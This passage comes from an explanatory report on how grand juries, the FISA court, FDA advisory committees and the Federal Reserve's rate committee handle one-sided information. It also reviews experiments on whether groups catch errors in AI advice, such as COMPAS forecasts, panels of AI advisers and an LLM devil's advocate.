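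In Chicago, prosecutors wanted to charge six protesters with conspiring to impede a federal agent. Grand jurors refused to indict after the first presentation, prosecutors cut the second short, and the third produced an indictment in October 2025. Transcripts later showed that a prosecutor had vouched for the case, excused a juror who objected to it and communicated with jurors outside the room. After Judge April Perry ordered the full transcripts, the government dropped the felony charge, and in May 2026 it dropped the remaining charges. More than 1,000 other presentations in the district are reportedly under review.

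The indictment looked like any other. Perry could discover the problem because there was a word-for-word record and she had the power to demand it. Few councils keep a comparable record of the conversations before a vote.

Courts have also begun to track grand juries' refusals to indict. In March 2026 the federal court in Washington ordered that a judge be told of each refusal, even if the suspect has not yet been charged. Northern Illinois has a similar rule, and in September the watchdog group CREW proposed a national one. If judges know about an earlier refusal, prosecutors will find it harder to quietly seek an indictment from another grand jury.

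### A court with one judge and one party

Judges who hear only one side can also miss what that side leaves out. In January 2026 the FBI searched the home of a Washington Post reporter, Hannah Natanson, with a warrant from Magistrate Judge William Porter. The prosecutors hadn't mentioned the Privacy Protection Act, which limits searches of journalists' work. After Natanson and the newspaper objected, Porter withdrew the government's permission to go through her files. He said he might have refused the warrant if he had known about the law. Just Security doesn't explain why Porter relied on prosecutors to point out a federal statute, but he wrote that he normally assumes they will.

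Natanson could object because agents had come to her door, but people under secret surveillance usually never find out. Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to review such surveillance in advance. The Chief Justice picks its 11 members from the ordinary federal judges, and they take turns sitting in Washington. When the FBI wants to wiretap a suspected spy, it assembles the facts, an agent swears to them, and Justice Department lawyers write the application. The court's staff lawyers usually get a draft about a week ahead and send questions back. Then a single judge decides whether there is probable cause to believe the target is working for a foreign power.

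Judges on the US surveillance court normally rule alone, so the court isn't a deliberative body in the usual sense. It is a useful comparison because a judge sitting alone can't leave the reading to colleagues, which means the volunteer's dilemma can't explain what the judge misses.

From 1979 to 2012 the surveillance court refused 11 of more than 33,900 applications, according to the government's annual reports to Congress. That is an approval rate of 99.97%, and critics called the court a rubber stamp. Reggie Walton, its presiding judge, responded in October 2013 by telling senators that 24.4% of applications over the previous three months had been changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions. Some changes corrected or added information, and others narrowed what the government could do. Walton had also explained that the government withdrew some applications after learning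 that a judge was likely to refuse them.

Later figures support the judge, who was defending his own court with only three months of data. For 2017 the federal courts reported 1,614 applications, of which the surveillance court modified 391 (again 24%), refused 50 in part and refused 26 entirely (1.6%). The rate of full refusals was about 50 times the old one, mainly because the newer reports also count drafts that the government withdrew when the court objected, so the judges may have been just as strict before.

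So the court's review was real, at least on the questions judges could raise from an application. They could notice that the evidence for one claim was thin, or that the government wanted to keep data for too long. Walton acknowledged the limit of this review in a statement to The Washington Post in August 2013, saying the court was "forced to rely upon the accuracy of the information" it received.

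### What the judges didn't know about Carter Page

In 2016 and 2017 the FBI obtained four successive orders to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's first campaign. Each was approved by a different judge. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications, seven in the first and ten more in the renewals.

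The FBI suspected Page partly because of his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. The applications omitted that he had been an approved contact of another US agency until 2013 and had told it about some of those meetings, which made his contacts with the Russians look much more innocent. The renewals also repeated claims from Christopher Steele, a former British spy, after his main source had contradicted some of them in an interview with the FBI.

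Before the first application, a Justice Department lawyer asked whether Page had worked with the other agency. The FBI agent on the case replied, wrongly, that the relationship was too old to matter, and the lawyer left it out of the application. When the question came up again in 2017, an FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page was "not a source." The FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty.

Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had caused the FBI to seek the surveillance, but he considered the explanations for the errors unsatisfactory. The department later conceded that the last two orders had lacked probable cause.

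The Page applications were unusual, so Horowitz's office also checked 29 others. FBI agents had to keep a file with a document supporting each factual statement. Four of the files were missing, and the other 25 all had errors or unsupported statements. The department then reviewed all 29 applications and told the court it had found 209 errors but considered only four material.

That is fairly reassuring about the typical application, within limits. A file of supporting documents can show that a statement is false or unsupported, but an agent could make only correct statements and still leave out the one fact that would change the judge's mind.

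### Lawyers appointed to disagree

The reforms after 2019 partly addressed omissions. The FBI changed its forms so that agents had to confirm they had passed on anything that might weaken the case. The department began checking some applications for missing facts as well as wrong ones. In 2024 Congress required the court to assign lawyers to examine applications that target Americans and give the judge a written analysis of their weaknesses.

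The court already had some outside advocates. A 2015 law, passed after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance, required the court to keep a list of at least five people who could argue before it, and normally to appoint one when an application raised a new or significant legal question. Their arguments have changed outcomes. In 2018, appointed lawyers objected that FBI agents could search a large database of intercepted messages for information about Americans without recording why. Judge James Boasberg largely agreed and found the FBI's rules inadequate. The government appealed and lost, and the FBI had to start recording its reasons.

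An outside lawyer can win that kind of argument by reading the rules and the statute. The Page applications depended on facts, and the 2015 law didn't require the court to appoint anyone for them. In 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to extend the requirement to other sensitive cases, including those involving political campaigns, but the bill never became law.

If the court had appointed a lawyer who saw only the application, she wouldn't have known about Page's work with the other agency. She might have asked about it, as the Justice Department lawyer did, and received the same wrong answer. Dietrich and List's result applies here too, because adding an opponent doesn't help much if she has the same evidence as the judge. She needs access to the FBI's files, or permission to question the other agency directly.

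The arguments against appointing opponents more often are that they take time, they must see secret material, and most applications are routine. If the department was right that only four of 209 errors mattered, appointing an opponent in every case would take a lot of work to find a few important errors. Appointing opponents in a random sample of cases, with access to the underlying files, would take less work.

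### A council with an AI-written packet

A council member with a staff report is in much the same position as a surveillance judge. She can see that two figures are inconsistent or that a clause goes too far, but not what the report leaves out. If she asks the official who submitted it, and the official asks the chatbot that drafted it, she may get a confident wrong answer, like the one about Page.

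Unlike a judge on the surveillance court, a councillor is free to ask someone else. Most council papers are public, and the people they affect can attend the meeting, so a council that hears only one side has usually chosen to do so.

The FBI agent also had a case to win, whereas a chatbot drafting an ordinance has no obvious interest in whether it passes, so its omissions may be less one-sided than a prosecutor's. But if the sponsor asks the chatbot to make the strongest case for the ordinance, it will probably leave out the objections.

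An agent who lies under oath can go to prison, and a prosecutor's office that misleads jurors can lose their trust. A chatbot is subject to neither consequence, so any penalty has to fall on the official who submits its output.

A council can use an AI model to produce the opposing case in minutes, far more easily than the surveillance court can get one. But a model given only the packet has the same handicap as an outside lawyer who sees only the application.

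## Two changes of procedure at the FDA and the Federal Reserve

Members who receive the same papers can judge them separately or watch one another and agree. Two US institutions changed a rule that affects which of these members do, and both have detailed records from before and after the change. In 2007 the FDA had its advisory committees switch from voting one after another to voting simultaneously. In 1993 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to publish transcripts of the meetings where it sets interest rates.

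### Voting in turn

The FDA convenes an advisory committee of outside experts when a drug or device is especially hard to judge. The members, mostly doctors and scientists, get briefing papers from the manufacturer and the FDA. They usually spend a day on the product before voting on questions such as whether it is safe enough. The votes aren't binding, but according to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, the FDA follows 97% of unanimous recommendations and 82% of majority ones.

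Until August 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud in the order they sat. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) quotes a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, where the chairman asked Dr. Katona to begin. Katona replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

The FDA worried about herding, in which later voters follow earlier ones against their own judgment. This can happen even if nobody is timid. Suppose a drug is equally likely to be good or bad, and each expert's own reading of the evidence is right 80% of the time. The first two experts vote yes. The third expert's own reading suggests the drug is bad, but when she combines it with the two earlier votes, there is still an 80% chance that the drug is good, so she votes yes.

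The fourth expert learns nothing new from her vote, so he and everyone after him are in the same position she was. If nine members all reason this way, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time, compared with 2% if they couldn't see each other's votes.

### How often the experts herded

Experts may agree because the evidence is clear, so agreement alone doesn't prove herding. Newham and Midjord collected 10,466 yes and no votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Committees were unanimous on 48% of questions when they voted in turn and on 29% when they voted at the same time.

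To separate herding from ordinary agreement, the researchers assumed that some members rely only on their own judgment while others also consider the votes already cast. Members cannot follow each other in a simultaneous vote, so the researchers used those votes to estimate how much experts agree without herding and how cautious they are. They then used the exact sequence of votes in the older meetings to estimate how much earlier votes swayed later ones.

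By one estimate, about half of the members were willing to follow earlier votes, but only about 9% of the votes cast in turn went against the voter's own judgment. The estimated share willing to follow was 55% among temporary members and 38% among regular members.

A few such votes can greatly affect unanimity, because a single holdout breaks it. When Newham and Midjord simulated a question on which yes and no were equally likely to be right, voting in turn raised the share of unanimous votes from 9% to 25%.

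The 9% may overestimate blind following. Members often gave reasons as they voted, so a good argument could have changed a later voter's mind, and the model would still count that as herding. At a 2003 meeting, one expert asked to pass so that he could listen to the others first, and the chairman let him but added that not everybody could.

### Votes with conditions attached

*Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) compared 38 votes from just before the change with 83 from the two and a half years after it. Unanimous votes fell from 45% to 36%, which could be chance with so few votes. Divided votes with a majority of at least 75% rose from 24% to 35%, so the combined share of the two stayed about the same. If the shift was real, it typically meant one or two dissenters on a panel that still largely agreed.

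Urfalino and Costa think the end of voting aloud mattered more. A member who speaks her vote can attach a condition to it. In February 2005, a few months after Vioxx's manufacturer had withdrawn the drug over safety concerns, a committee voted 17 to 15 to let it return. Four of the 17 had said things like "Yes, but only for children," which did not answer the question the FDA had asked. Without those four votes, the count would have been 15 to 13 against.

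Under the new procedure, members vote silently, at first by raising their hands and later by pressing a button, and explain their votes afterward. Abstentions rose from 0.5% to 4.1% of votes, probably because some members who would have said "yes, but" now abstain.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, which covers 1,091 votes at 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, found that the share of unanimous votes fell from 45% to 26%, or to 32% after accounting for differences between products and committees. But it counts a vote with one abstention as divided, so some of the drop may come from members who would previously have voted "yes, but" and now abstain. Newham and Midjord counted only yes and no votes and still found a drop of 19 percentage points, so abstentions can't be the main explanation.

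### More questions before the vote

A member who votes after her colleagues can learn what they think from their votes, without asking. If everyone votes at once, she has to find out during the discussion, so the voting rule could change how members behave hours before the vote.

The transcripts fit this idea. After 2007, members addressed 9.9% of questions to a fellow member by name, up from 8.0%, and speaking time was more evenly spread. The discussions also covered a wider range of subjects, measured by how far apart the words were in meaning. The researchers attribute just over half of the drop in unanimity to these broader discussions. That share is uncertain, because the range widened by only a few percent, and a run of harder cases would also have broadened the discussions and made votes more divided.

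The same study followed what happened to the drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved:

| | Voting in turn | Voting simultaneously |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Later withdrawn over safety or effectiveness | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Approved without the FDA's strongest safety warning but given one later | 14 of 43 (33%) | 6 of 68 (9%) |

Committees recommended about the same share of drugs as before (72% against 67%), so they hadn't simply become stricter. The fall in withdrawals could still be due to chance. The fall in late warnings remained after the researchers accounted for newer drugs having had less time to cause problems.

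Part of the explanation is that more drugs carried the warning from the start (53% compared with 39%). Committees that ask better questions would spot more risks before approval. But the FDA had just been through the Vioxx scandal, and might have put more warnings on labels regardless of what its committees did.

### What else changed in 2007

All the committees switched on the same day, so researchers can't compare them with committees that kept the old rule. The FDA was also tightening its limits on members' financial ties to drug companies. That is unlikely to explain much of the drop in unanimity, since *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found only a weak link between such ties, as the FDA defines them, and votes for approval. The drop also appeared when the researchers looked only at the three years on either side of the change, and at panels where most members had served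 under both rules.

*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined divided votes on one FDA device panel from 1997 to 2005 and found that members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority, the opposite of what simple herding would produce. But it excluded unanimous votes, where herding would have been most complete. The effect also appeared when members voted simultaneously, so speaking order may matter even when members can't see each other's votes.

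Simultaneous voting very probably reduced unanimity, probably in part because members herded less. The evidence that it improved recommendations is weaker but encouraging.

### The transcripts nobody knew about

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, has 19 members when all its seats are filled. Seven are governors based in Washington and 12 are presidents of regional banks. All of them take part in the discussion, but only 12 can vote at any one time.

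Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, as Congress pressed the Federal Reserve, most members learned that staff had also kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the existing transcripts with a five-year delay, and then extended this policy to future meetings. Its chair, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements."

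Researchers thus have word-for-word records of people who thought they were speaking privately and of people who knew they weren't. These records are useful because the committee's formal votes don't show most of the disagreement. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) reports that between 1970 and 2008, 22% of the recommendations members voiced differed from the final decision, but only 7% of formal votes were dissents. The University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) attributes the committee's public unity to the chair's unusual power.

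In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) studied what members said as well as how they voted at 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997. They found that members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposals less often once they knew that the public would read their words. Iaryczower and colleagues found the same over a longer period. Before the change, governors' recommendations differed from the chair's proposal 29% of the time. Afterward, that share was about ten percentage points lower, adjusting for economic conditions, while the regional presidents' disagreement with the chair fell much less.

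### Better prepared and less willing to object

Publicity can make members work harder and object less, because they want outsiders to think they are competent, which may help them get their next job. A member looks competent when she brings her own figures, but she risks looking incompetent if she dissents alone, because competent people tend to agree with each other.

Suppose that good forecasters are right 90% of the time and poor ones 60%, and that their errors are unrelated. Two good forecasters agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and two poor ones only 52%. Someone who reads the transcript without knowing the right interest rate will therefore still suspect that a committee that often disagrees is less competent. A newcomer has the most to lose from this suspicion because she has no reputation to protect her.

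In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tested both effects on the 149 meetings that Greenspan chaired. They used software that groups words that tend to occur together into topics. After 1993, members interrupted each other less, relied more on scripts and cited more numbers.

The economy was also changing in those years, so the researchers compared newer members with experienced ones in the same meetings. Each meeting has two main parts:

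- **The state of the economy:** Members prepare for this part over several weeks. After 1993, newer members cited more numbers than before and covered more topics, relative to experienced colleagues.
- **What to do about it:** Greenspan usually spoke first, and the others reacted. Here newer members spoke up less often, covered fewer topics and used less language of dissent.

So the same people seem to have prepared more and then objected less. Hansen and colleagues also found that newer members' choice of topics came to have more influence on what their colleagues, especially Greenspan, later discussed. They conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. That seems plausible, but influencing a committee's discussion doesn't necessarily improve its decisions.

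Iaryczower and colleagues also conclude that publicity helped overall, but for a different reason. They doubt that extra effort mattered much, because members already had large staffs to gather information. They estimate that members made better recommendations mainly because they held back their usual leanings toward high or low rates to look unbiased. By the same estimates, recommendations improved in recessions but got worse in booms. Nobody can observe the correct interest rate, so "better" depends on the researchers' model.

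### How far to trust the comparison

The Federal Reserve's case is stronger evidence than the FDA's in one respect. Nearly everyone on the committee was surprised to learn that the transcripts existed, so members hadn't asked for the change because of how their meetings were going.

A simple before-and-after comparison could still mislead, because the economy grew steadily in the later 1990s with stable inflation, which left members less to disagree about. Comparing newer members with experienced ones largely solves this problem, but it detects only differences between the two groups, so it would miss any increase in caution that publication caused equally in both.

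Some arguments may also have moved out of the meeting. Greenspan used to visit the other governors in their offices the week before a meeting and explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues got stronger results when they looked only at the regional presidents, who work outside Washington, so these visits probably don't explain their findings. The visits could explain part of the larger drop in disagreement among governors.

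### Whether dissent measures scrutiny

Disagreement fell at the Federal Reserve while preparation apparently rose. At the FDA, disagreement and questioning both rose. If a council's votes become more divided, its members may therefore be reading more carefully, or they may be reading as little as before and quarreling more.

The effect of publicity seems to depend on what the audience punishes. Newer members of the interest-rate committee spoke more cautiously, whereas Chinese directors with a reputation to protect objected more, probably in part because they can be penalized for staying silent. If a city council member holds up a meeting to question a fee, her colleagues will remember the delay, but if she misses a wrong fee, voters may never find out.

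### From expert panels to councils

A council could easily adopt the FDA's change. Members who vote by roll call could write down their votes before reading them out, which would keep the votes public. Newham and Midjord found that voting in turn does the most harm when each member has only a vague idea of the right answer, as a council member does after skimming the packet.

However, the benefit would probably be smaller than at the FDA. A cardiologist and a statistician bring different knowledge to a drug review, and both have heard from the company and the regulator, whereas council members often have only the same staff report. A simultaneous vote also doesn't help with items on a consent agenda.

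*Innovation Adoption by Committee* gives some reason for caution even about expert panels. It found that discussion makes FDA committees considerably more accurate, but changing the discussion rules or the members doesn't reliably improve results.

Publishing transcripts would change less on a council than it did at the Federal Reserve, since most councils already meet in public. Company boards are more like the Fed's committee before 1993, because they meet in private and their members have careers to think about. If a board published its discussions, its directors might well prepare better but move some of their arguments from the boardroom to phone calls beforehand.

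Neither change would prevent members from being influenced by something they had all seen before the meeting. If the packet contains an AI system's recommendation, it can influence them in the same way as hearing someone else vote first, even if they all vote at the same time.

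## Groups given AI advice, in experiments and in practice

Groups given AI advice sometimes make better decisions overall than people working alone, but there is little evidence that they are better at rejecting wrong advice. Researchers have been testing whether groups catch AI mistakes that a single reader would miss for more than 25 years, mostly on students and paid online participants.

### A second person at the controls

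Some early research on automation bias concerned aircraft, where computers were taking over work that crews used to do. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka (2000) tested whether a second crew member makes people less likely to rely on a faulty computer. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail.

The 144 participants were students, not pilots, and formed 48 one-person crews and 48 two-person crews. The pilot used a joystick to follow a moving target on a screen, and had to press a button whenever the plane passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into the red. An automated aid announced these events and recommended what to press. In the two-person crews, both students were responsible for watching the map and gauges, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve.

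The aid failed to announce six events, and six times it recommended an action that the map or gauges contradicted. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right. On average, the crews still missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations. Two-person crews did no better than one-person crews on either measure.

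So the crews missed about 31% of the unannounced events. If two people each missed that share independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. An experiment of this size would very probably have detected an improvement that large. The co-pilots also had arithmetic to do, which may explain part of the result, but council members have other work to do too.

In an earlier experiment in the same report, 80 students worked alone, half with the aid and half without. Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with it missed 2.4 on average, while students without it missed only 0.2. Overall, the aid still helped, as students with it handled about 89 of 100 events correctly, compared with about 84 for students without it. A council that starts using AI drafts could likewise end up with fewer faults in total but be less likely to notice the ones that remain.

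Skitka also tried three remedies on the crews. Showing the word "Verify" with every recommendation made no difference, and neither did telling students beforehand that they must verify. Students who were taught the typical errors and how to avoid them followed 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 after the normal training. But the explanation didn't reduce the number of unannounced events they missed, perhaps because a wrong recommendation gives people something to check.

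### Groups that had to agree on a forecast

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, compared groups with individuals on a task closer to a committee's work. Online participants judged whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. For each defendant they saw eight facts, such as age, race, earlier offenses and the current charge. They also saw a forecast from COMPAS, a commercial program that many US states have used. The researchers knew the real outcomes because the defendants were from Florida in 2013 and 2014.

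Of the 326 participants, 93 worked alone and 233 formed 92 groups of two or three. Everyone began with practice cases and learned how often COMPAS had been right. Each person or group then judged six new cases. Group members discussed each case in a chat window and had to agree on an answer. Everyone earned 40 cents for each correct answer.

| | Individuals | Groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judged the case correctly | 55.3% | 57.8% |
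| Followed the forecast | 60% | 73% |
| Followed it when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |

The difference in accuracy could easily be chance, but the differences in how often they followed the forecast are too large to be chance. COMPAS was right on 56.7% of the cases in the pool, so a group that followed every forecast without reading anything would have done about as well as the groups that talked.

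Groups were about as confident as individuals overall, but more confident when they correctly rejected a wrong forecast (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale). After correct decisions, group members credited the program more, and themselves less, than individuals did. After wrong decisions, groups and individuals didn't clearly differ in how they divided the blame between the program and themselves.

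Discussion may have narrowed the racial gap in accuracy. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while groups were only 1.8 points less accurate. But the other measures of fairness showed no reliable difference between groups and individuals.

In the chat logs, many groups began by discussing the forecast, and some used it to settle disputes, which may explain why they relied on it. "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine," wrote one participant. In another group, a member disagreed with a forecast of reoffending because the defendant had only one prior offense, committed as a juvenile. The others immediately agreed with the objection. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups tend to accept a forecast when members have weak and conflicting opinions, and to reject it when one member objects strongly.

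Requiring everyone to agree may have made this worse, because a divided group needed some way to finish. A council can settle a disagreement with a 5–4 vote, but members with no strong opinion about a water fee are in a similar position to the undecided groups, and the figure already in the draft is the easiest to agree on.

In 13 of the 92 groups, members had started with clearly different views of how race or the seriousness of a charge affects the risk. These groups followed the forecast 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest, but they weren't reliably more accurate. Thirteen groups are also too few to settle whether more varied groups are more likely to resist the forecast.

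### More agreement without better checking

Groups followed 76% of right forecasts and 68% of wrong ones, a gap of 8 percentage points. The gap for individuals was 10 points. Groups followed the program more than individuals did, but were no better at telling when it was wrong.

Whether this is a problem depends on how good the advice is. Suppose the forecasts were right 90% of the time, and groups and individuals still followed right and wrong forecasts at the same rates as before. Groups would decide correctly in about 72% of cases and individuals in 61%, because groups would reject fewer of the right forecasts. But groups would also accept 6.8 wrong forecasts in every 100 cases, compared with 5.3 for individuals. If the forecasts were right less than about 54% of the time, individuals would be more accurate. The rates would surely change with the quality of the advice, so these figures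 only illustrate the tradeoff.

An experiment that reports only overall accuracy can make a group look like a good final check when the group mostly follows good advice. A business that uses AI to sort thousands of small claims might gladly accept some wrong approvals in exchange for high overall accuracy. Wrong approvals matter more when a council votes on a demolition permit, especially if no one else will look at the permit afterward.

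Recent experiments with individuals show the same difficulty. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode AI advice in 30.5% of trials, but about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Richer displays of the advice changed how often people followed it but not how well they told good advice from bad. So even if staff often overrule an AI system, they may not be catching its mistakes.

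Rarely overruling an AI system can also be sensible. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with the help of two AI systems, and only 7.7% of their final answers differed from both systems' answers. On their own, the people were right only slightly more than a third of the time, while the combined teams were right 81.7% of the time. They would have done much worse if they had kept their own answers more often. A low rate of overruling, like a high approval rate, therefore doesn't by itself show a lack of scrutiny.

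### Deciding before seeing the answer

The participants in the COMPAS experiment saw the forecast before they decided. A group might rely less on AI advice if its members had to commit to an answer first. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues tested this with 46 master's students and 19 logic puzzles. The AI was a mock-up with prepared answers, 13 right and 6 wrong. The first nine were all right, to build the students' trust.

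Every student began each puzzle with a private answer. What happened next depended on the arrangement:

- **Individuals** saw the AI's answer and had two minutes to decide.
- **AI-first teams** of four saw the AI's answer and then had two minutes to discuss it.
- **Group-first teams** of four talked for a minute and gave a joint answer. They then saw the AI's answer and had another minute to reconsider.

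Individuals got 69% of answers right, about the same as the AI. Group-first teams got 75% and AI-first teams 79%. Teams accepted fewer wrong AI answers than individuals did, and group-first teams seemed to accept the fewest. But group-first teams more often stuck to their own wrong answers when the AI was right.

The experiment is far too small to show which order is better. The paper reports six teams, though its results imply seven, and the difference between 75% and 79% is less than one puzzle per team. AI-first teams also had twice as long to discuss the AI's answer, so the order wasn't the only difference.

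In the study by Natali and colleagues, the effect of discussion can be separated from that of the AI only for the group-first teams. Discussion alone reduced these teams' total errors from 38 to 32. After they saw the AI's answers and talked again, the total fell to about 19. The advice apparently helped more than the first discussion did, even though almost a third of it was wrong. This seems to contradict the paper's conclusion that talking with peers improves performance most.

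A larger experiment on timing, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), tested individuals rather than groups. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same face, with advice from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one version, they decided first and saw the AI's judgment only if it contradicted theirs. They followed it less often than people who saw it from the start, and were more confident when they rejected wrong advice. But they also rejected more correct advice, and their overall accuracy didn't change significantly.

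Letting people choose whether to see the advice didn't reliably help either. Those who asked for a plain "match" or "mismatch" answer followed it more, but when people could instead ask for a score of how similar the faces were, they followed the AI less.

So forming an opinion first seems to make people more attached to it, whether it is right or wrong. This is useful when a wrong approval would do much more harm than a wrong refusal. It can make decisions worse if members' first opinions are poor, as they may be when a council considers the technical standards for a water system.

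The student teams accepted less bad advice than individuals, while the groups with COMPAS accepted more. The private answers may have helped, but the tasks also differ. A student who sees why the AI's answer to a logic puzzle is wrong can show the others, but nobody in a group chat can prove that a particular defendant won't reoffend. Discussion should therefore work better for a mistake that one member can demonstrate, such as a zoning district that doesn't exist, than for a dispute about how many data centers the town will attract.

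### Panels of AI advisers

A member who distrusts one chatbot can ask several. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied how people respond when AI advisers agree or disagree. In the main experiment, 260 online participants each judged 50 cases of one type. Some predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, some whether a defendant had reoffended, and some whether a speed dater wanted to meet a partner again.

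Participants gave an answer, saw the advice of one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was a simple prediction model that was right on 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of the model's reasons. Results were about three or four percentage points better with three AIs than with one on the income and dating tasks. Five were no better than one on any task.

The position the AIs agreed on mattered more than the number of AIs. The table gives the results for panels of three when the participant had at first disagreed with most of the AIs.

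| Task | Gave up a right answer when all three AIs were wrong | Gave up a right answer when two were wrong | Corrected a wrong answer when all three AIs were right | Corrected a wrong answer when two were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 79% | 40% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 68% | 35% | 59% | 37% |

When one of the three AIs dissented, overreliance fell by half or more, but people also became much less likely to accept correct advice from the other two. Dissent did not clearly improve people's final judgments. On the income task, people who had disagreed with the panel were right slightly more often in the end when the AIs were unanimous, and there was no reliable difference on the other tasks.

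When one AI in a panel of five dissented, participants' agreement with the majority fell significantly on two of the three tasks, including from 94% to 79% on the dating task. When the panel split three to two, participants' final answers were no more accurate than their first ones, and participants became less confident on two tasks. Some said that disagreement among the AIs confused them.

Unanimity was fairly good evidence in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, because the AIs were more often right when they all agreed. It would be weaker evidence from chatbots that tend to make the same mistakes, like the nine models whose errors made them equivalent to about two independent judges. Participants could see that the AIs agreed, but not how independent the AIs were. Even these AIs had all learned from the same 500 cases.

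Giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone had no overall effect on accuracy or reliance, though one participant said "the third agent, William, felt a bit pushy."

All these participants decided alone. In a group, one member could report that three chatbots approve of an ordinance, and colleagues might treat this as three more votes in favor. Another member could weaken that impression by mentioning a fourth chatbot's objection. But if nobody looks into the objection and it only makes members hesitate, it will delay good ordinances as readily as bad ones.

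### A chatbot that argues the other side

A chatbot can also raise objections during the meeting. Groups have long asked a member to argue against the favored option as devil's advocate. The role is awkward because the member may argue badly for a view they don't hold, or annoy colleagues by arguing well. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, used a language model in this role.

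The 350 participants formed 120 groups and again predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each member made a private prediction before seeing the AI forecast, and the group then decided by majority. The researchers had deliberately trained the forecasting model on data that excluded Black defendants with few earlier offenses. In the test cases, it predicted correctly for 37.5% of those defendants and 62.5% of the others. The practice cases included none of the defendants it handled badly, so participants had no warning. Similarly, a chatbot that has drafted well for other towns could fail without warning in a town with unusual laws.

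Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, a language model played that role and objected either to the AI forecast or to the majority opinion. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or joined the conversation and answered members' arguments.

Only one of these four versions, the one that objected to the forecast and took part in the conversation, significantly improved accuracy. The improvement was small and barely statistically significant ($p = 0.047$). The researchers compared four versions on three main measures, so one result like this could easily be chance. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong forecasts, which was the main reason to try a devil's advocate.

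The method may still have promise. Groups with the successful version averaged almost 200 more written words than groups without a devil's advocate, so they at least discussed the cases more. But they rated their own performance the lowest of all, and found their teammates' contributions less precise and useful than groups without a devil's advocate did. A council that judged the method by how members felt after the meeting might abandon it even if it worked.

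The devil's advocate ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old. It repeated itself and asked about facts that weren't in the case file, and one participant proposed to "let the devil dance by its own." A current model would surely argue better. But if it were given only the forecast and the facts that the group already had, as this one was, it would still face the same problem as the surveillance court's appointed lawyers. Chiang and colleagues suggest giving the devil's advocate more information, such as which cases the forecasting model had learned from. That might have been more useful than better arguments, because the group could have learned which forecasts to doubt.

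### Parole boards and tumor boards

Members of real boards know their subject and have more than 40 cents at stake. Pennsylvania's parole board began receiving machine forecasts of whether each inmate would be arrested again after release, and whether the arrest would be for a violent or a nonviolent crime. According to a 2017 evaluation by the criminologist Richard Berk, the forecasts apparently didn't change the share of inmates the board released, but they did seem to change which inmates it released. On balance, the evidence pointed to fewer new arrests for both violent and nonviolent crimes.

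This suggests that the board made good use of the forecasts, but it doesn't show how well members checked them. Rearrests could have fallen because members weighed each forecast against the inmate's file, or because they simply followed the forecasts and these were better than the board's earlier judgment. Distinguishing these explanations would require data on how often the board overruled a forecast and what happened afterward.

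A parole board can see only some of the mistakes it makes by relying on forecasts. When it releases someone wrongly forecast to be safe, a new arrest reveals the mistake, but when it keeps someone in prison because of a wrong forecast of violence, no one ever learns that he would have been harmless. The board can therefore rely too much on pessimistic forecasts for years without any sign of it in its results.

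At a hospital tumor board, surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists meet to recommend a treatment for each cancer patient. Comparisons of these boards with AI systems often report only how often the two choose the same treatment. If the board decided without seeing the system's answer, this figure can help evaluate the system, but it doesn't show whether the board would catch the system's mistakes.

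In a study that Somashekhar and colleagues presented in 2019, a tumor board in India decided on 1,000 cases and then looked at the recommendations of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that predates today's language models. The board changed its decision in 13.6% of the cases, most often because the system provided evidence for newer treatments. So the specialists were willing to revise their decisions, but didn't do so lightly.

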